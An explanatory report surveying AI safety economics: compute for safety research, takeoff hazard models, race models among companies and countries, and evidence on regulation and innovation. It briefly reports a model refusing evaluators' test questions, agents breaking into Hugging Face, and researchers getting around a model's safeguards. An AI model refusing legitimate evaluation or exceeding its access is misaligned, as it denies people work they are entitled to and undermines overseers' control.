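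Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. The model returned on July 1, almost three weeks later, with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A stronger safeguard at launch might have avoided the interruption, but one incident can't show how often such safeguards recover their cost.

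Fable 5's safeguards also made the model harder to assess. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Customers who rely on such tests had less information when deciding whether the model was worth paying for.

### Computing power for safety research

In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Both figures understate the share somewhat, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if developers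 coordinated to slow down.

Others have promised or proposed much more. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a four-year effort to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, suggests that the government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

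The plan's obvious weakness is that a regulator can't easily tell safety research from capability research, since much research is a mixture of the two. To discourage cheating, the group would make companies publish the code and results of work done with the safety share. A company that used the safety share for capability research would then pay for all the chips but share the benefit with its competitors. But the rule may also lead companies to keep their best code out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only if the research turned out to be mostly about safety.

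### How Gan models a takeoff

To give safety research more compute, an AI company must take it from other uses. Gan uses a mathematical model to ask whether that compute should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model covers a "takeoff", the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. It includes one company, which completes the takeoff in 18 months at full speed. The company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

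Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Its speed depends on the compute that goes into capability research:

progress per month = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the company's total compute, and x is the share of it used for capability research. φ(F) is AI's contribution to its own development, which grows tenfold during the takeoff. Progress scales with the square root of research compute, so extra compute brings diminishing returns. If the company halves its research share, progress at any given date and capability level falls to about 71% of its former speed. The takeoff then lasts 22.1 months, only 4.1 months longer than before, because total compute keeps growing.

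The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Hazard is the chance per month that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × progress per month] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability around for a month, since it gets repeated chances to do harm. The term k(F) is the danger that comes with each further gain in capability, however long the gain takes. S is safety knowledge, and it reduces both kinds of danger by the same proportion. In the main scenario it grows like this, where s is the share of compute for safety research:

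growth of S per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)]

If the company devotes 5% of its compute to safety, it learns enough to halve the hazard at any given capability every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what the company learns from watching models it has already released. If the company raises the safety share to 14.8%, it learns about 36% faster and halves the hazard about every six months.

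Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff to get the overall probability of catastrophe. If the total is H, the probability is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

### Taking the compute from customers

Gan lets a regulator reduce the risk as far as possible, provided that no stage of the takeoff comes more than 12 months late and customers lose no more than a set share of their service. In the main scenario, that share is 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

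If all the extra compute for safety comes from the customers' share, that share falls from 45% to 35.2%, the safety share rises to 14.8%, and capability research stays at 50%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57.7%.

The company can reduce the risk of catastrophe further, for the same loss of service, by doing more of its safety research early. In the best plan that Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute. Its share falls in steps, back to 5% once capability is halfway to its final level, around month 15 of the 18. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%. Early research helps more because it reduces all the danger still to come. It also takes less service away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

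This plan delays no new capabilities, but it gives customers less access to existing models. The extra safety therefore reduces innovation only if innovation includes people's use of AI as well as the development of more capable models.

### Taking it from capability research

Slowing capability research gives researchers longer to learn before each new level of danger, but it also means people live with each level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers.

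The slowdown also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. How much they lose depends on what happens to the chips after the takeoff, when capability research no longer needs them. If all those chips can serve customers straight away, each month of delay deprives customers of a lot of service. Taking compute from customers then removes about a third more hazard than taking it from capability research, for the same loss of service, so the compute should come from customers. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, taking compute from capability research has an advantage of about the same size, so capability research should contribute too. The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff.

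The answer also depends on how the company already divides its compute. Once capability research takes more than 64% of it, diverting a little to safety causes so little delay that capability research is the better source in any case. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that a company like Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

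Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, yet it uses most of that compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. Gan infers that the company values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn. If so, when Anthropic moves a chip from capability research to safety research, it gives up something it values more than that revenue. A regulator who also counts the risk to everyone else would give that loss less weight.

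Further safety costs more and more, as on the possibility curve. Gan's best plans give these probabilities of catastrophe if all the chips can serve customers after the takeoff:

| Service that customers lose | Only customers give up compute | Capability research may too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

If the compute for safety measures comes only from customer service, losing the first 11.5% of service reduces the probability by 24 percentage points, while losing the last 34.6% reduces it by only six. By then very little compute is left to take from customer service, so it makes sense to slow capability research as well.

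### Where the numbers come from

Gan's results illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months and the 75% risk "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. Gan assumed the 50/5/45 split, the tenfold rise in research speed and the relationship between the compute used for safety research and the knowledge it produces.

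The model also assumes that safety research works well. The AI Futures Project guessed that outside risk assessments, with legal limits on risk, might lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to around 40%. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and uses it to calculate how fast researchers learn. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends on the assumption that a year of safety research would help that much.

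For readers who find 75% too high, Gan runs the model again from 25%, and the best plan reduces the probability to 14%. Gan also lowers the assumed effect of the pause from 40% to 10% in this run, so the plan cuts total hazard by about half in both cases, and the second result does not independently support the first.

The most important assumption may be that the danger ends with the takeoff. Gan also tries a version in which the danger from the most capable models continues and falls only as safety knowledge grows. If the shares of compute are fixed in that version, with about 14.5% going to safety, the probability of catastrophe is over 99%. The model also represents competitors only through a 12-month limit on delay, though Gan uses the same equations elsewhere to study companies that race each other.

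## How competition raises the cost of caution

A delay hurts a company much less if its competitors delay too. If it waits alone, they can take its customers and reach the next generation of models first. A safety measure can therefore be a small burden for the industry as a whole but a large one for a company that adopts it alone. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem, which differ mainly in how much danger one cautious company can remove while the others carry on.

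### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's s is the probability that no disaster follows.

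A team scores 1 if it wins safely, and every team scores 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the rival. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can still win by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader stays ahead by choosing the highest level of safety at which its rival gains nothing by cutting corners:

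leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80%. Extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the best two, which also makes the winner less safe. A team that cuts its safety encourages its competitors to do the same, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains in restating the model. More surprisingly, *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger grows when the teams know more about each other.

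### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

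When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though whoever builds AGI can expect to lose money. In a hypothetical example, AGI would earn its builder $100 billion if all went well, but there is a 60% chance that it would cause a catastrophe costing every company $100 billion. A company that builds AGI can then expect to lose $20 billion, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But the company can expect to lose $60 billion if a rival builds AGI, so it tries to build it first.

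Dziuda likewise argues in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a company whether or not it joins the race to build AGI, so it may as well try to win. This holds only if its rivals will build AGI anyway. A company with just one or two serious rivals might reduce the danger by dropping out.

The critical number of companies also affects whether limiting computing power makes AGI safer. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer. In a crowded industry it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with few competitors it can make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few companies.

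### What a month's delay costs

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts three competing companies into the takeoff model from the previous section. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three, and each accounts for a third of the danger. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's final value. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08.

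With these figures, if all three companies wait a year, each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize and loses only about 3% of its expected value, because the rewards arrive later. If one company waits a year alone, its chance falls from 33% to 17% and it loses about 27% of its expected value. These estimates don't account for any reduction in danger.

To find out when a company would choose to wait, Gan compares the costs and benefits of one more month. V is the amount by which a month's delay by the whole industry would reduce total hazard over the takeoff. One company that slows down alone gets only its own share of that reduction:

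benefit of waiting a month alone = V / N

cost of waiting a month alone = r + κ(N − 1)π / N

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later. κ (kappa) measures how strongly the prize favors speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The second part of the cost comes from the company's lower chance of winning.

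A racing company stops speeding up where cost and benefit are equal. Multiplying both by N gives:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all companies slow down together. They get the full reduction in hazard and none falls behind, so they stop where V = r.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The racing figure is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. A company acting alone accepts another month's delay only if an industry-wide delay of that length would cut total hazard by at least 0.083. The companies acting together would accept it for a cut of 0.0025, about a thirty-third as much.

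| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
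| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69-month figure is a poor guide to how slow AI development should be. The companies in the model care only about what they will own at the end, so sales along the way have no value to them. The calculation also excludes patients who would benefit from earlier medical discoveries and people outside the companies who would suffer in a catastrophe.

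Gan chose κ so that three racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. That choice determines the 8.3%, so the figure is not an estimate of real competitive pressure either. The calculation does show that if the danger really is as high as 75%, impatience and disregard for the risk to others together account for only 0.75% of the 8.3%, so competition for the prize has to explain the rest. But a company could also race because its leaders think the danger is far smaller.

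Gan therefore repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing company then accepts a month's delay for a hazard reduction of 1.7%, about seven times the figure under a common rule. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, that change alone would close 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the high-risk case.

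Those percentages depend on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, the prize explains only 20% of the gap in the lower-risk case and 39% in the high-risk one. If the probability is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes companies settle on spending half their compute on research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but those surveys also cover futures without a rapid takeoff, so the figure for a takeoff should be higher.

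### When one company slows down

In the high-risk case, suppose one of the three companies cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute. Its rivals cut their share too, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. By Gan's formula, the cautious company's chance of winning the prize drops to about 1%.

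Smaller sacrifices have smaller effects. If one company goes down to 10%, the others settle at 46% and the probability of catastrophe is 68%. If all three go down to 10%, the probability is 52%.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one company can convincingly commit to caution. Gan finds that competitors can either slow down or speed up in response to one company's caution. When the prize is small compared with what the companies will own anyway, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up.

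Gan's companies would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately, because then none could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves. Foreign competitors could also use the published findings.

### Racing faster with better safety

Competition can also cancel part of what a safety measure achieves. In Gan's model, when all three companies have to raise their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they also increase capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, whereas it would fall to 4.1% with the same safety share and a common rule on research.

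The companies speed up because better safety makes each month of delay less valuable, while the prize for arriving early stays the same size. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster for a similar reason. Gan measures the effect more directly by making safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, this would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise research to 61% of compute, and the probability falls only to 66%. In the runs with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

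Real companies would probably offset less of the safety gain than the companies in Gan's model. The modeled companies can take compute from customers without losing any revenue that matters to them, but real companies need that revenue to pay for chips. Even in the model, most of the added safety remains, so a requirement to do more safety research is still worth having, though its effect will be smaller than an estimate that assumes unchanged speed.

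### A race between volunteers

Researchers have little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more money immediately, but each one raised the chance that the player would have a setback after winning or tying the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and players didn't know exactly when it would end.

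Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no support for either prediction. Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to follow their opponent. An Unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of being ahead or behind was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

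The experiment leaves out two things that matter in the race models. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the researchers could not compare racing with working alone. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt competitors and everyone else. The results suggest that one company's recklessness could spread to others, but that finding came from a search after the main predictions had failed, so it needs a new test.

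### What company employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the full text. The signatories write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace development deliberately. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for doing so.

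Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. A person could therefore sign without believing that a slowdown was necessary yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

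The statement is good evidence that many senior people at these companies feel unable to slow down alone. It can't show how strong the pressure is, and a company that would have moved fast anyway has a reason to blame competitors. Bueno de Mesquita adds, in the UChicago Harris article, that companies may support industry-wide rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Companies sometimes act alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had to pause model training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Both companies responded to dangers in their own models. A months-long slowdown over a future danger that every developer shares would be much harder to justify to investors.

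### Rivalry between countries

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, works out when this description fits two countries such as the United States and China.

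Each country chooses either normal development or accelerated development, which pays less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries pay a cost, c, if either accelerates, to represent the added risk of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

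(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone. The table shows one country's expected payoff for the invented values A = 120, B = 20 and x = 0.2. With these values, accelerating alone gains the country 30 before subtracting the cost.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 20 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 80 | 60 |
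| Holds back | Accelerates | 20 | 0 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When c is 20, accelerating is always the better choice, and both countries end up with 50 instead of 70. When c is 40, a country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, but if it expects the rival to accelerate, it accelerates too, because 30 is better than 0. This is a coordination game, and a treaty has a better chance here than in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

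The model assumes that a single reckless country imposes the full cost c, so its rival can't reduce the danger by being careful. This may understate how useful restraint is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two reckless projects could be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the cost were 40 with one reckless project and 75 with two, a country would do better to hold back regardless of what its rival did.

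Countries can also revise their choices over time and show restraint when others do. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when AGI still seems distant and ordinary progress brings large benefits in the meantime. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer because the game ends when it arrives, and countries can no longer threaten to retaliate.

Many opponents of AI regulation assume that being first matters a great deal. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rivals. This belief rests on the premises that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development substantially, and that racing ahead without them makes the country more secure.

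Abiri rejects all three. He answers the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that weakens its safety rules gains only a brief advantage. Abiri also argues that a race without rules gives more people, including the country's adversaries, access to powerful tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

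The shrinking gap is a strong reason to doubt that deregulation can produce a lasting lead under present conditions. It is a weaker reason if AI starts to speed up its own development. In Gan's takeoff, the second half of the progress takes only about three of the 18 months. A country three months behind would be halfway through when its rival finished, so even a short lead could be decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race as well. A government that treats its rival's plans as fixed will therefore overestimate what it can gain by accelerating.

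### Whether rivals can restrain themselves

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that people use the label too readily. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence gains W if it can control the system and loses D if it can't, with a probability p of losing control. If its rival has agreed not to build, breaking the agreement pays only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. It therefore stops paying when:

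p > W / (W + D)

Building alone stops being better than nobody building at a 10% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, and at a 1% risk if it would be 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because neither case includes a rival who could win.

The essay gives a good reason to think that an agreement is possible, but caution still puts a country or company at a disadvantage if it acts alone. Above the threshold, the race becomes a coordination game, in which the best response to a racing rival is usually still to race. The participants may also disagree about the risk, p. If one government puts it at 2% and the other at 30%, the first may think winning is worth breaking the agreement, while the second thinks both should avoid the danger.

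Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two companies could slow down without any agreement or government rule. In their model, the companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, on a scale where 1 is the fastest a company can develop AI. Danger begins only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, and generally grows as the gap widens.

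Two companies that are level with each other and with safety knowledge earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing if:

effective hazard > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here α is the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own progress at full speed, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress reduces them. If racing together would raise profits by 10% a year and safety advances at 60% of full speed, the hazard has to exceed 4% a year. This is only a minimum, because each company may still be tempted to break away.

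Fudenberg and Koh compare two simple strategies, racing and pacing. In pacing, the leading company pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety until either safety or its rival catches up. When the hazard is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both are stable, and which one happens depends on expectations. When the hazard is high, only pacing is stable. Faster safety progress and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain.

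By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the losers equally, the danger doesn't affect whether a company would prefer to win or lose. That reasoning works when somebody will build the dangerous system at about the same time anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a leader that pauses reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival then has the same reason to pause. With several companies close to the frontier, one leader's pause would achieve less, so their result for two companies may be too optimistic for today's industry.

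Whether companies can sustain pacing also depends on how much they can see of each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a company can develop stronger models internally for some time before anyone else finds out, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowing more about rivals can reduce safety, because the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once. Knowing a rival's strength can then help a team decide how much safety to give up, but it can't help the team respond if the rival pulls ahead later. AI companies make such decisions repeatedly, so they have more reason to want to know what their rivals are building.

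## Whether stricter rules slow innovation

A rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of being careful alone, but it can still slow the whole industry. Economists have studied whether rules have this effect in medicine, privacy and labor law. Binding rules for frontier AI are too new to study with the same methods, so much of the argument about AI depends on how well the findings from those fields apply.

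### How a rule can slow innovation or help it

The most visible burden of stricter rules is the cost of compliance, but they can also delay a product that is otherwise ready. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young firms in which the cost of getting a moderate-risk medical device through US review averaged $24 million and the delay averaged ten months. For a high-risk device, the average cost was $75 million. Such costs may deter a small company from even starting. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the products that companies chose not to build.

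Stricter rules can also help innovation. Investors take less risk if they know in advance which tests a product must pass, and customers may buy sooner if an outside body has checked it. Research that Galasso and Luo (2024) review in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* suggests that strict quality requirements encouraged adoption of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, by easing concerns about quality. Rules can also redirect research. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) note in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* that carbon prices moved patenting from combustion toward clean technology. Rules that prevent an accident may also avoid the harsher rules that would have followed it.

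In the 1990s the economist Michael Porter argued that the benefits of regulation can outweigh the costs even for the regulated companies, because well-designed rules stimulate innovation that partly or fully offsets the cost of compliance. In the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, regulation leads firms to innovate, and in the strong version, that innovation also leaves them more competitive than they were before. If a rule costs a company $10 million a year and pushes it to invent a cheaper way of testing that saves $6 million a year, the weak version holds for that company, but the strong version fails because the rule still costs it a net $4 million a year.

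Researchers could refute the weak version of the hypothesis by showing that regulated firms invent no more than similar unregulated ones. They could refute the strong version by showing that regulated firms remain less profitable or productive after they have had time to adapt. Either test works only if people define a well-designed rule beforehand, because otherwise anyone can defend the hypothesis by saying that the rules that failed were badly designed.

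Tomić and Dragičević write that the weak version has some support but that economists still dispute the strong one. The result also depends on the measure. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer, which found that environmental standards raised companies' research spending but did not necessarily lead to more successful patent applications.

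The strong version also needs an explanation for why a company would do something profitable only when a rule requires it. In frontier AI, one plausible reason is that rivals can copy a good testing method. The company that pays to develop it gets only part of the benefit, so each company waits for another to do it.

### Europe's privacy law

The best-known evidence that rules slow innovation comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

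Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, so the missing apps would not all have been failures. Using a model of supply and demand, the economists estimate that consumers will eventually lose about 32% of the value they get from apps.

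Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of those apps itself. Google was carrying out its first large clear-out of outdated apps around that time, and its store lost almost 117,000 apps in a single day, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which already removed old apps regularly, had no similar drop. A comparison with unaffected apps might have settled the matter, but the law covers any app that processes Europeans' data, wherever its developer is, and Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are difficult to find.

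The clear-out better explains the apps that disappeared than the fall in new ones, although Google's stricter reviews may have kept some new apps out too. Janßen and colleagues also report a survey of 650 German developers, which avoids this problem because the developers said what they had done. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law therefore deterred some innovation. The survey is weaker evidence that the law removed a third of all apps, though it reached only developers who were still in business.

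Studies of venture capital, or investment in young companies, have a stronger design. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared data-heavy industries with other industries in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. An economic shock that hit all European companies equally would not distort this comparison. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

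An earlier version of the same work covered 97,717 deals. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) reports that European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. The fall was sharpest for companies that depend on data, and companies raising money for the first time lost more than those that had raised it before. But the researchers found no statistically significant fall in deals by European investors, and the decline in American investment eased over time. Many American investors also stopped leading deals and joined European partners who knew the local rules. These studies show that a rule can make foreign money harder to get, but they don't measure how many inventions Europe lost as a result.

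The effect should be weaker for frontier developers, which are few, rich and mostly American, than for the thousands of small companies that build products on their models. A rule that covers only the largest models would spare these small companies the paperwork, but they could still be affected if developers pass on the cost of complying or restrict what the models can do.

### A threshold in France

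French labor law allows an unusually clean test, because many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms normally innovate more when demand grows in their export markets, but those just under the threshold responded much less than others. This is apparently because an invention that required them to hire more people would push them over it.

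Aghion and colleagues used a mathematical model of how firms grow to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The dip below the threshold comes directly from the data, but the 5.7% depends on the model's assumptions. The damage was limited to incremental patents. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway has a reason to try for a large success that will easily pay for the new duties.

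Rules for frontier AI have thresholds too, usually an amount of training compute or revenue. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can hardly keep its revenue below $500 million, so the French effect is unlikely to slow the leaders. But the thresholds could discourage a smaller company from growing into a competitor, or lead it to train a model just below the compute limit.

### Lighter rules for medical devices

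Medical devices are a closer comparison because their makers face a safety review before they can sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts high-risk devices in Class III, which generally requires clinical evidence. Makers of moderate-risk devices, in Class II, usually have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of low-risk devices, in Class I, generally only have to register their facilities.

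Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved device types to a lower class. He compared them with several groups of devices that had not changed class at the time, including some that the FDA reclassified later.

| Outcome | 12 types moved from Class III to II | 56 types moved from Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
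| Firms submitting their first device | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Serious adverse events | Small rise, not significant | Significant fall |

The 600% increase starts from a very low level. A type of device in Class III attracted about one new firm every ten years, and after the move it attracted about seven in the same period. The increase in patents is more impressive, because there were already about eight a year for each type. Smaller firms with little experience of regulation increased their inventions the most, which suggests that the old rules had protected established companies.

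The safety results are less certain than the innovation results, especially for the riskier devices. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* described the adverse-event findings in an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy for the move from Class III to Class II.

Rogers attributes the fall in serious adverse events after the move to Class I partly to the threat of lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could use their compliance with FDA rules as a defence in court, and losing that defence gave them more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which have more to lose because a small firm can escape a large judgment by going bankrupt. The threat of lawsuits thus partly replaced the review.

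This is good evidence that unnecessary review can suppress a lot of innovation, but it doesn't support lighter rules for frontier models. The FDA chose established devices with comparatively good safety records. Rogers concludes that early deregulation can increase risk while people are still learning how a device fails, and frontier AI is at that stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods that failed in new ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

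Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for review when the possible harm is enormous, because no company is large enough to pay for a catastrophe it causes. Lighter review would make more sense for AI products whose failures people understand and whose makers can compensate anyone the products injure.

### Why Europe lags behind

Critics of regulation often point to Europe, which has stricter digital laws than the United States and far fewer large technology companies. In a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević tried to measure how much of this gap is due to regulation. They compared research spending as a share of the economy in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023.

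| Factor | Share of the EU-US gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Availability of venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

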